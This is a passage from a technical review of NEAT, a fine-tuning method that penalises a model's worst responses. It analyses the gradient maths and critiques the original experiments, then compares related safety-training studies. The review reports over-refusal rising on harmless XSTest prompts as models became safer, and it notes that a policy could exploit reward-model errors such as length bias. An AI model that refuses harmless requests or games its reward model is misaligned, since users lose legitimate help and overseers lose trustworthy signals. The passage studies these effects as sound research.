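At the start of training, a small β keeps the penalty well below the SFT term. The SFT gradient shrinks as the model learns the best response, however, while the penalty's gradient grows as the worst response becomes less likely. For the two target tokens, with β at 0.1, the sizes are:

| Probability of the target token | SFT pull on the best token | Penalty push on the worst token |
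|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

Successful training moves the best token towards the bottom row and the worst token towards the 0.01 row. If their probabilities reach 0.99 and 0.01, the penalty's push is about ten times the SFT term's pull, even though β has not changed.

The combined gradient does not go to zero even in a shared context. When the best token has a probability of one and the worst has zero, the gradient is still −β for the best token's logit and β for the worst token's, so training keeps moving the logits apart. This barely changes the two probabilities, but the parameters continue to change, which may affect other responses.

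The total loss has no lower bound because it subtracts the penalty term, which can grow without limit, even though the SFT term and the ranking loss cannot fall below zero. If both of those are zero and β is 0.1, a worst response with a loss of 50 gives a total of −5, and one with a loss of 500 gives −50. A smaller β makes the total fall more slowly but doesn't give it a minimum.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) notes that gradient descent on a well-defined loss has established convergence guarantees, which many gradient ascent methods lack. In practice, developers stop training after a set number of steps, so the outcome depends on when they stop as well as on β.

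Earlier methods combined similar ingredients without this problem. Liu and colleagues describe SLiC-HF, whose loss for a chosen response *y_w* and a rejected response *y_l* is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log p(y_w \mid x) + \log p(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

The first part of the loss pushes the rejected response down only until the chosen one leads by the margin δ. The last part is an SFT term with weight λ on a good response *y\**. Neither part can be negative, so the total has a lower bound of zero.

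NEAT's stored samples might also concentrate the penalty on a few responses. In Qiao and colleagues' pseudocode, the program adds every new sample to the training data and never removes any. If it picks the worst response from everything it has stored for a query, a very bad sample from early in training could remain the worst for the rest of the run. The penalty would then lower the probability of the same text each time the query came up, long after the model had stopped producing anything like it. But their equation for the ranking loss includes only the original responses and two new ones, so the program may discard older samples.

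### Long bad responses count for more

NEAT adds up both the SFT term and the penalty term over all the tokens in a response. A rough measure of the penalty's relative strength is therefore

$$\beta \times \frac{\text{tokens in the worst response}}{\text{tokens in the best response}}$$

If the best response is a 15-token refusal and the worst is a 300-token set of harmful instructions, this ratio is 20β. A penalty weight of 0.05 would make the two terms equal by this measure, and a weight of 0.1 would make the penalty twice as large as the SFT term. If the best response is long and the worst is a curt remark, the penalty is small relative to the SFT term. The measure doesn't account for differences in token probabilities, which also affect the size of each gradient.

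The ranking loss does not have this imbalance because it averages over tokens. For each pair in the wrong order, a ranking loss with a weight of 1 applies a factor of 1/300 to each token of a 300-token response. A penalty with β = 0.1 applies a factor of 0.1, which is 30 times as large.

This imbalance matters most for harmful requests, because the ideal answer is often a short refusal and the harmful one a long set of instructions. A developer who chose β using typical conversations could end up with a much stronger penalty on these requests. Qiao and colleagues do not report their values of α and β, so readers cannot work out how strong the penalty was in their experiments. Averaging each term over its own tokens would remove the imbalance, and their code may do this even though their equations do not.

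### When the best response becomes less likely

The two terms can be rearranged to show how closely they resemble DPO:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} - \beta L_{\text{pen}} = -(1-\beta)\log p(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) - \beta\,\big[\log p(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x)\big]$$

NEAT's objective can be split into an SFT term with a weight of 1 − β and a term that rewards a wider gap between the best and worst responses. DPO also rewards a wider gap, although the incentive weakens as the gap grows. The closest available evidence on how NEAT's two terms interact therefore comes from experiments that add an SFT term to DPO.

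The gap in likelihood between the better and worse responses can widen while both become less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred responses' average log-likelihood falls even as the preference loss decreases. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that both the chosen and the rejected responses became much less likely after DPO, on training and test data.

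To study the problem in its simplest form, Razin and colleagues first used SFT to train models to give the preferred one-word answer to prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred answer's average probability before DPO and at its lowest point during DPO.

| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Before | Lowest |
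|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Some of these falls were harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", much of the lost probability went to variants of "Yes" with a lowercase letter or a leading space. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most, so the model became more likely to agree even though both training responses expressed disagreement.

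The logit calculation cannot produce this result. If training could move every logit freely, the best token in a shared context would always become more likely for any β up to 1. In a real model, each logit is the inner product of a token vector and a hidden vector representing the context. Training also changes the hidden vector, which affects all the logits at once. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one prompt with one-word answers, the preferred answer cannot lose probability if the hidden vector stays fixed.

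When the hidden vector can change, DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. For similar words, much of what the two vectors share cancels out. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it. Training therefore moves the hidden vector mostly perpendicular to the vector for "No", which favours whichever tokens have vectors pointing in that direction.

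The same thing can happen with full responses, and it can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often, though both already refused most of them. They sampled two responses to each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe prompts, and ran DPO with refusals as the preferred responses. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on the test prompts.

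For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. The preferred refusal was the one a reward model scored higher, and DPO made the other less likely. Because refusals resemble one another, the preferred ones also became less likely, and harmful answers took their place. Training separately on pairs in which both answers were harmful caused a similar fall.

An SFT term on the preferred response prevented the drop in both models. This is the most relevant result for NEAT, which always has such a term. But DPO on only the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, by a measure based on the model's hidden vectors, raised the refusal rates more than the SFT term did. DPO on a separate set of human-labelled responses from many different models did not cause displacement.

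### How much protection does the SFT term give?

Razin and colleagues also derive how an SFT term changes the course of training, and the same calculation works for NEAT's two terms. Let *g_b* and *g_w* be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the best and worst responses with respect to all the model's parameters. For very small steps, the log-likelihoods change at the rates

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p(y_{\text{best}} \mid x) = \lVert g_b \rVert^2 - \beta\,\langle g_b, g_w \rangle$$

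$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p(y_{\text{worst}} \mid x) = \langle g_b, g_w \rangle - \beta\,\lVert g_w \rVert^2$$

The inner product ⟨*g_b*, *g_w*⟩ is positive when a change that makes one response more likely also makes the other more likely, which is often the case for two answers in ordinary English. The SFT term then raises the probability of both responses, and the penalty lowers it for both. The worst response can still become more likely if β is too small, and the best response becomes less likely if β is too large.

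Suppose that *g_w* has a length of 4, the angle between the gradients is 60 degrees, and β is 0.1. When *g_b* has a length of 1, the log-likelihood of the best response rises at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. After the model has learned the response fairly well, *g_b* might have a length of 0.1. The rate is then 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01, so the log-likelihood of the best response begins to fall.

If the penalty makes the best response less likely, the SFT term's gradient on that response grows and pushes its probability back up, so the drop is usually self-limiting. The model would tend to end up learning the best response slightly less well than with SFT alone. DPO without an SFT term has no equivalent way to restore a preferred response's probability after it falls. However, the SFT term directly supports only the responses it trains on, not other good answers to the same queries or answers to queries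 missing from the training data.

NEAT's negative prompts should reduce the risk, because displacement is worst for similar pairs and a deliberately harmful answer is less similar to a good one than a second refusal would be. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs at different levels of similarity. Training on the most similar pairs greatly lowered the log-likelihood of preferred responses, while training on the least similar pairs raised it. The advantage would disappear if the model declined to follow the negative prompt, because the best and worst responses might then both be refusals.

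Response length is also a problem for NEAT here. Among the pairs that the similarity measure rates as most harmful, the rejected response is often the longer one. The measure sums the hidden vectors over all the tokens in each response, and the inner products between these vectors are nearly always positive (in over 99% of cases for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback). Each extra token in the rejected response therefore tends to increase its overlap with the preferred one. A long harmful answer paired with a short refusal may cause more displacement than its meaning would suggest.

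Qiao and colleagues report perplexity and reward scores but do not track the log-likelihoods of the best and worst responses during training, so it is unknown whether NEAT causes displacement.

### From one step to a whole run

The calculations above describe single small steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, warn that the squeezing effect may be a poor guide to a full training run in which positive and negative terms interact. To find out what each term contributes over time, they collected the finished model's responses to held-out prompts, then went back to checkpoints, copies of the model saved earlier in training. At each checkpoint, they measured whether the gradient of the positive term, which makes good responses more likely, moved the model towards those final responses or away from them. They did the same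 for the negative term, which makes bad responses less likely.

For NPO, an unlearning method that trains only on bad examples, the negative part moved the model towards its final responses at every checkpoint. Losses that combine a positive and a negative part behaved differently. In Pythia-2.8B, trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and tested with prompts from the same dataset, the positive part produced most of the movement towards the final responses, and the negative part had no clear effect in that direction.

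On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, which the model had not trained on, the positive part at first moved the model towards its final responses and the negative part moved it away. Later, the two swapped roles. Qwen3-1.7B behaved similarly. Removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered the model's win rate, so the part that pointed away was still useful. Wang and colleagues conclude that each part restrains the other.

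They also studied PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that, like NEAT, sample new responses during training. With both methods, the negative part pointed away from the final responses throughout and largely offset the positive part. The researchers think this may help the model keep exploring alternatives. NEAT might behave more like these methods than like DPO, but it also trains on fixed responses from the dataset, and its penalty lacks PPO's limit on how much each update can gain from changing a token's probability.

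Wang and colleagues then tested a version of DPO that starts training with all its weight on the positive part and gradually moves it to the negative part. This version had higher average win rates than standard DPO in three-run comparisons on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

NEAT's balance would also tend to shift towards the penalty, even without a schedule, because the SFT gradient shrinks while the penalty's does not. This may help early in training, when the model still has most to learn from the best response. But later, DPO pushes less on pairs that the model already separates well, even when the schedule favours the negative part, whereas NEAT keeps pushing at full strength on responses that are already very unlikely.

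## What did the original experiments show?

The only known results for NEAT come from Qiao and colleagues' own experiments. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 3, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. To save memory, they used LoRA, which leaves the model's original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They trained on the 112,000 HH-RLHF samples and kept the other 12,500 for testing.

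The original experiments compared NEAT with SFT, DPO and RRHF. DPO started from the SFT model. RRHF used the settings from its original paper, which had suited an older model, so it might have done better with tuning.

### Reward and perplexity

| Method, from highest to lowest reward | Mean reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| NEAT with positive prompts (NEAT-PP) | −2.56 | 14.68 |
| NEAT | −3.432 | 14.45 |
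| RRHF | −3.910 | 16.86 |
| DPO | −4.045 | 18.62 |
| SFT | −4.956 | 13.2 |

NEAT's mean reward is 0.478 higher than RRHF's. If the scores follow the usual formula, a person would prefer NEAT's response about 62% of the time. Positive prompts add another 0.872, nearly twice as much.

The gaps are too large to come from the choice of test samples. Even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of a mean over 12,500 samples would be under 0.03. But results also vary between training runs, and Qiao and colleagues report only one run per method.

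NEAT's perplexity was 14.45, which is higher and therefore slightly worse than SFT's 13.2. The paper describes it as "slightly lower than SFT", but this is probably a slip, because the paper's explanation, that SFT trains directly on the chosen responses, would account for a higher figure for NEAT.

Qiao and colleagues also don't say which text they measured or which model computed the perplexity. Yuan and colleagues used a separate model to score their models' output. By that measure, the dataset's good responses had a perplexity of 21.46 and Alpaca's responses 14.34, so a lower figure can mean blander text. Qiao and colleagues' explanation better fits a measure of how well each trained model predicts the dataset's chosen responses, where SFT would have an obvious advantage.

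On either reading, NEAT did not collapse into empty pleasantries, as RRHF did when it sampled during training and its perplexity rose above 60. The reward curves run to about 3,500 training steps and level off around the third pass through the data, so the penalty did not ruin the model in that time. But without knowing β, we can't tell whether the model stayed fluent despite a strong penalty or whether the penalty was too weak to have much effect. NEAT's perplexity was lower than RRHF's, but NEAT also trains on the model's own best samples, which could lower perplexity enough to hide some damage from the penalty.

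### The reward model is also the examiner

Qiao and colleagues name only one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, and apparently used it for both training and evaluation. NEAT uses that model's scores at every step to pick the best and worst responses. SFT and DPO, as usually run, learn from the dataset's labels and don't use those scores. The reward column therefore partly reflects how much each method was trained on the scores used to evaluate it. Qiao and colleagues appropriately conclude from these figures only that NEAT "effectively optimizes against the given reward model".

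The reward model makes errors that a language model could exploit. Its model card (FsfairX, 2024) gives results on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The reward model was right on 99.4% of ordinary chat pairs, 65.1% of difficult chat pairs and 88.8% of safety pairs. Guessing would get 50%.

FsfairX may also favour longer responses. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model that is probably FsfairX or a close relative, since it has the same base model and nearly identical RewardBench scores, and FsfairX's page links to the paper. That reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.06 with response length, against 0.19 for another reward model, but the language model trained with it still gave significantly longer responses than the paper's SFT model did. Qiao and colleagues do not report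 response lengths, so some of NEAT's gain could come from longer answers.

### Thirty comparisons by Claude

Qiao and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to choose between two responses to each of 30 samples drawn at random from the test set. The last column below, which is not from their paper, gives the p-value from a two-sided sign test that drops the ties. This is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if each side were equally likely to win every remaining comparison.

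| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT against the dataset's chosen response | 24 | 2 | 4 | 0.00001 |
| NEAT against DPO | 20 | 6 | 4 | 0.009 |
| NEAT against RRHF | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0.12 |
| NEAT-PP against NEAT | 27 | 1 | 2 | 0.0000002 |

RRHF is the most useful comparison for judging the penalty, because it shares NEAT's other two loss terms. It is also the weakest result. With 27 decided comparisons,

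$$p = 2\sum_{k=18}^{27}\binom{27}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{27} \approx 0.12$$

Two equally good models would produce a split of 18 to 9 or wider about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for NEAT's share of the decided comparisons runs from 46% to 83%, which includes both a slight disadvantage and a very large lead. Thirty samples are therefore too few to tell whether NEAT is better or the models are equally good. If the same two-to-one ratio had held over 60 samples, p would have been about 0.02.

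The order in which a judge sees two responses can also affect its choice. Dong and colleagues shuffled the order when they trained a model to compare responses, because such models may favour the first one. Qiao and colleagues do not mention shuffling, and they report no human judgements of the finished models. They list filtering by human raters among their contributions, but their method section describes scoring only by the reward model.

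The 24-to-2 result against the dataset's chosen responses is unlikely to be due to chance, but those responses are easy to beat. In one printed example, a user asks whether there is a simple tool for putting on shoes. The dataset's response is "What are you talking about?", while NEAT suggests a shoehorn or a dressing stick.

*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, started with 112,052 HH-RLHF pairs, apparently the same training set that NEAT used. Its developers removed pairs with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which left 75,815. The chosen responses in these averaged 79 tokens, compared with 439 and 1,055 in two other preference datasets. Training on the unfiltered prompts made their model noticeably worse at coding and following instructions. Qiao and colleagues mention no such filtering.

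The same analysis casts some doubt on NEAT's premise that most HH-RLHF pairs are close calls and few contain a clearly bad response. *Rufus-Air* used a different reward model and found an average reward gap of 4.18 in its filtered pairs, which would mean that a person nearly always prefers the chosen response. Filtering may have changed the gap, and a minority of terrible responses could account for much of the average. But the shortage of bad responses may be partly due to the reward model that Qiao and colleagues used.

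### Which change produced the gain?

Unlike RRHF, NEAT samples new responses during training, adds deliberately bad ones and subtracts the penalty. Qiao and colleagues credit NEAT's success to the bad responses, the larger ranked dataset and the sampling. They report no run with β set to zero and everything else unchanged, so the penalty's share of the gain is unknown. The penalty could even have made the results worse, if the other changes helped enough to outweigh it.

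Increasing the number of responses per query from two to four by itself raises the number of pairs in the ranking loss from one to six. This loss also includes any bad response, whether or not the program penalises it separately.

Yuan and colleagues found that extra responses can raise reward substantially without any penalty. When they trained Alpaca with RRHF on only the dataset's two responses to each query, its average reward was −1.31. Adding four responses sampled before training raised it to −1.02. Sampling from the improved model and training again raised it to −0.96, and a third round raised it to −0.94. Qiao and colleagues do not say how many responses per query their RRHF baseline had. If it had only the dataset's two, NEAT's extra responses could explain much of its lead.

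Dong and colleagues provide similar evidence from a model with the same Llama 3 base. In each of three rounds, they sampled responses from the current model, picked the best and worst with a reward model, and used them as a chosen and rejected pair for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of chat quality, the length-adjusted win rate was 10.2% after SFT, 22.5% after ordinary DPO and 31.3% after the three rounds. A model can therefore gain a lot from its own best and worst samples by using DPO's loss instead of NEAT's subtraction.

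NEAT-PP's lead over plain NEAT is the clearest effect in the study, and it comes from positive prompts. Claude preferred NEAT-PP in 27 of the 28 decided comparisons (96%), whereas the difference in mean reward corresponds to a win rate of only about 70%. Qiao and colleagues say only that NEAT-PP "incorporates positive prompts to generate responses", so it is unclear what the prompts did. They probably led to better responses during training, which gave the SFT term better text to imitate. The published reward curves, which show NEAT-PP ahead during training, are consistent with this.

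Alternatively, the model may also have received the positive prompt when it generated its test responses. Some of the gain would then come from asking for a good answer, and the other methods should have had the same prompt. On either reading, the improvement comes from asking for better responses rather than from penalising bad ones.

### No separate test of harm

Qiao and colleagues present NEAT as a way to stop models producing harmful output, but they report no rate of harmful responses. Their data probably include some relevant conversations, since HH-RLHF has a red-teaming part, but they average the scores over the whole test set.

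That average could rise without any improvement in safety. By Bai and colleagues' figures, about 27% of the comparisons came from red teaming. If NEAT's test set has the same mix, a gain of 0.65 on the helpfulness conversations and none on the red-teaming ones would account for NEAT's whole lead over RRHF. Reporting the two parts separately would have been an easy improvement, although a higher reward on the red-teaming conversations would still not show how many responses were harmful.

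The printed sample responses concern screwdrivers, chipped nails and shoes, so they do not show whether the penalty reduces harmful output. Qiao and colleagues also did not test their claim that the penalty discourages bad content even under negative prompts, which they could have done by giving the finished model the negative prompt and reporting its responses. They tested no adversarial prompts.

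### The missing experiment

A direct test of the penalty would train several copies of one model with the same data and the same α, varying only β (say, 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3). Researchers could remove degenerate pairs from HH-RLHF, then generate one response to each query with the positive prompt and one with the negative prompt. They would score this pool once and use it unchanged for every copy. The copy with β at zero would still be trained on the bad responses through the ranking loss, so any consistent difference from it would be due to the penalty. Three runs at each value of β would show how much the results vary by chance.

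A second set of runs would sample new responses during training, as NEAT does. The data would gradually diverge between these runs, because models trained with different values of β generate different responses. This divergence is part of how the penalty works in practice, but it would make the second set hard to interpret without the runs on frozen data.

The judge should be independent of the reward model used in training. *Rufus-Air* used one reward model for training and reported win rates from a separate language model, Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers evaluating NEAT would need to show the judge each pair of responses in both orders, and should have people check a sample of its decisions. They should also report response lengths and the log-likelihoods of the best and worst responses.

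The test prompts should cover all three kinds. Plain harmful requests would measure ordinary safety. Instructions to act harmfully should include the training prompt, rewordings of it and quite different instructions, to test whether the model has learned to resist bad instructions or only to recognise the training prompt. For adversarial prompts, the attacker should run a new search against each trained model, since a prompt optimised against one may fail on another for reasons unrelated to safety. The tests should also include harmless questions, because a model that refuses everything would pass the other tests.

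These sets would need to be much larger than 30 prompts. If the model without the penalty gave harmful responses to 10% of prompts and the penalty halved that rate, researchers would need about 435 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

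## Does penalising bad responses reduce harmful output under adversarial prompts?

Penalties related to NEAT's can sharply reduce harmful answers to plain requests. The evidence for adversarial prompts is weaker because the tests are either small or combine the penalty with other training that could explain the result. All the evidence on harmful output comes from methods whose losses differ from NEAT's, because Qiao and colleagues did not measure harmful output separately on any kind of prompt.

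### Plain harmful requests

Lu, Sinha and Varakantham found in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) that a model can learn to avoid harmful answers without seeing any safe answers to harmful requests. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary instructions and answers plus 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The harmful answers came from the models themselves, since a base model fine-tuned only on ordinary instructions will often follow harmful ones too. The researchers kept 1,000 answers that OpenAI's moderation service flagged as harmful.

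Their training loss is an SFT term on the ordinary data plus a weighted penalty on the harmful answers. They tried two penalties. The first, called NLCL, is

$$L_{\text{NLCL}} = -\log\big(1 - p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)\big)$$

It falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely and cannot go below zero, so its effect on training weakens, whereas the loss that NEAT subtracts can grow without limit.

The second penalty takes its name, EMD, from the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one probability distribution into another. It uses embeddings, the vectors with which a model represents tokens. Tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. At each position in the harmful answer, training moves the model's average predicted embedding away from that of the harmful token:

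$$L_{\text{EMD}} = -\sum_t \Big\lVert e_{y_{\text{bad},t}} - \sum_k p_k\, e_k \Big\rVert^2$$

Here *p_k* is the probability of token *k* at that position and *e_k* is its embedding, scaled to a length of one.

Suppose the harmful answer continues with "steal", and the model gives "steal" a probability of 0.6, "rob" 0.3 and "sorry" 0.1. Moving 0.3 from "steal" to either of the other words makes the harmful answer less likely by the same amount, so both changes have the same effect on NLCL. Now suppose the embeddings are (1, 0) for "steal", (0.96, 0.28) for "rob" and (0, 1) for "sorry". The squared distance in the EMD loss rises from 0.05 to only 0.09 if the probability moves to "rob", but to 0.40 if it moves to "sorry". The EMD loss therefore discourages paraphrases, which can otherwise gain much of the probability that a harmful token loses.

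Lu and colleagues penalised only answers that the moderation service had flagged, whereas NEAT penalises whichever response scores lowest. They also applied the SFT term and the penalty to different queries, so the two never act in opposite directions on the opening words of the same answer.

The models answered 518 harmful requests from four sets, covering hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. After 500 training steps with either penalty, the moderation service classed all of Llama 7B's answers as safe. The other three models showed a similar trend. KTO, a preference method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad, did not bring a comparable improvement.

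The moderation service had also selected the harmful training answers, so the models may have learned to avoid specifically what that service flags. Harmfulness scores from a separate classifier also fell steeply, to an average of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, which makes this somewhat less of a concern. Lu and colleagues note that this classifier rarely gives exactly zero, even to safe answers.

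The most useful comparison is with Safety-Tuned Llamas (STL), an earlier method that trains on safe answers to harmful requests. Lu and colleagues trained STL on the same data but replaced each harmful answer with a safe one from a commercial model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also repeated the training with fewer harmful requests. The table shows the total number of harmful answers across the four test sets.

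| Model | Harmful requests in training | STL | NLCL | EMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1,000 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 7B | 500 | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| Llama 7B | 300 | 50 | 12 | 4 |
| Llama 7B | 100 | 80 | 55 | 5 |
| Llama 13B | 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama 13B | 500 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 13B | 300 | 16 | 1 | 3 |
| Llama 13B | 100 | 75 | 74 | 6 |

With 300 or more requests, penalising the harmful answer worked better than imitating a safe one in every row. This is the best available evidence that negative examples can improve safety more than an equal number of positive examples. With only 100 requests, NLCL lost most or all of its advantage, while EMD kept nearly all of its own. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to EMD's effect on words with similar meanings. NEAT's penalty, like NLCL, acts only on the likelihood of the exact response, so NLCL's results are a better guide to NEAT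 than EMD's are.

The size of NLCL's advantage over STL depends heavily on one test set, I-CoNa, which has 100 requests. On Llama 7B, I-CoNa accounts for 70 of STL's 80 failures and 42 of NLCL's 55. On the other three sets combined, STL had 10 failures and NLCL had 13.

### What the penalty costs on other prompts

Lu and colleagues also checked the quality of ordinary answers, because a model that answered every harmful request with gibberish would pass a harmfulness test. On AlpacaEval, they had GPT-4o mini compare each model's answers to 805 prompts with those of an older OpenAI model. NLCL's win rates ranged from 2.5 percentage points below SFT alone to 0.6 above it, and EMD's were 0.3 to 1.3 points above it. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so these differences could easily be chance. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions, stayed within 0.6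 points of SFT alone.

KTO did much worse on AlpacaEval, where Llama 7B had a win rate of 35.5% with KTO and 56.1% with SFT. Lu and colleagues blame KTO's reference model, which was an untuned base model. KTO rewards answers for being better than the reference model's, and a base model's poor answers are easy to beat.

Over-refusal was a bigger problem. Lu and colleagues tested for it with XSTest, which contains 250 harmless prompts that look harmful, such as "How to kill a Python process?", and 200 harmful ones. Their training data contained no refusals, yet the models refused more harmless prompts as they became safer. When the researchers plotted over-refusal against safety at successive stages of training, STL, NLCL and EMD all followed the same curve.

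In these models, refusals evidently gained some of the probability that the harmful answers lost, which is better than gibberish gaining it. This also means that the penalty did not teach the models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones any better than safe examples did.

To reduce over-refusal, the researchers added 3,335 harmless prompts containing suspicious words to the training data, with helpful answers written by another language model. Llama 7B then became less safe with either penalty. When they raised the penalty weight to compensate, it began giving some answers in languages other than English. They suspect the machine-written answers caused this, because training on such text has degraded models in earlier experiments. But the problem grew with the penalty weight, so the penalty may also have contributed.

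### Safe examples without a penalty

How a penalty compares with training on safe examples depends on how good those examples are. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) varied the safe answers used in SFT and measured harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of plain harmful requests. One kind of safe answer, labelled "Hard", appears to be a short fixed refusal. Another, called NEST, explains why the specific request is harmful and redirects the user. They then fine-tuned each model further on harmless data to see whether it stayed safe.

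| Safety data | Safe answers | Harmful after safety SFT | Harmful after further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do Not Answer | Hard | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Do Not Answer | NEST | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| SORRY-Bench | Hard | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| SORRY-Bench | NEST | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| BeaverTails | Hard | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| BeaverTails | NEST | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Each dataset was used with a different base model, so the rows are comparable only within a dataset. Within each dataset, better safe answers substantially reduced harmful output without any penalty. These rates are much higher than the 2.7% that Lu and colleagues measured for Llama 7B with STL, but the two studies used different models, requests and judges. Zhang and colleagues' table includes no model trained with a penalty, so it cannot show how much a penalty would have helped. It does show that almost any alternative can look good when compared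 with training on a weak set of safe answers.

A small experiment suggests why fixed refusals are weak. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. Within about 100 steps, both sets of models reproduced their fixed response almost perfectly, even on harmful prompts held out of training. The researchers conclude that a model learns a fixed refusal much as it would learn any fixed string, with little connection to what the user asked. Later training can then easily overwrite the refusal.

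After further training on harmless data, every model in the table gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests (last column). Lu and colleagues did not fine-tune their penalised models again, so it is unknown whether a low probability for harmful answers would last any longer than a high probability for refusals.

### Searching for rare bad outputs

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) provides a second line of evidence. It presents a method that uses NEAT's subtraction almost unchanged to address a weakness of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples responses from the current model, makes those with above-average rewards more likely and makes the others less likely. It can directly lower the probability of a bad response only if that response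 is sampled. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad responses, so training on them nearly stops.

In one experiment, each pass through the training data sampled five responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 100,000 responses in total. A model that gives a bad response once in a thousand times would produce about 100 bad examples per pass. At a rate of one in a million, it would produce about one every ten passes. Training may miss failures that rare, but a service handling a billion queries would still give about 1,000 bad responses.

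The proposed remedy, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad responses. The ideal distribution for these responses is

$$p_{\text{bad}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\kappa\, r(x, y)}$$

where *p* is the model being trained, *r* is the reward and κ sets how strongly low rewards count. Suppose the model gives response A, with a reward of −2, once in a thousand times and response B, with a reward of −4, once in a million. If these were the only two responses and κ were 1, A would get over 99% of the probability in this distribution. With κ at 5, B would get about 96%. The best values in the experiments were generally between 5 and 30, although the right value depends on the reward model's scale.

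The training program draws several responses from the second model and weights them so that, together, they approximate this distribution. It then updates the main model to lower

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} - \beta L_{\text{pen}}$$

where *L*_RL is the reinforcement learning loss and *L*_pen is the same cross-entropy loss that NEAT subtracts, averaged over the weighted bad responses. The second model also keeps training, so it can follow the main model as that model's remaining faults change.

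RePULSe has no SFT term or ranking loss. In the main experiments, a further penalty on drift from the starting model helps preserve fluency. RePULSe's search puts more weight on low-reward responses that the model might still give to the plain query, which avoids the apparent mismatch between that query and NEAT's negative prompt.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues considered a gentler penalty called unlikelihood, which pushes hardest on tokens that are still likely. They chose plain gradient ascent instead because unlikelihood would probably do little to responses that are already rare. This is a reasonable argument for a penalty that doesn't weaken as responses become rarer, at least when rare failures are the target. But the squeezing effect is strongest when the penalised response is improbable, so this choice also increases the risk to other responses.

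### What the search achieved

The researchers first tested the idea on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to complete "This man is a" with at most two tokens, and used a toxicity classifier as the reward model. They counted an output as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Ordinary reinforcement learning quickly lowered the total probability of these outputs but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

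By the end, however, typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor". Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues attribute the repetition to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a strong drift penalty, the model produced more varied and natural phrases, such as "college professor". The repetition did not show up in the average reward, so neither of the two main measurements would have revealed it.

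They then trained two larger models on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
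| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

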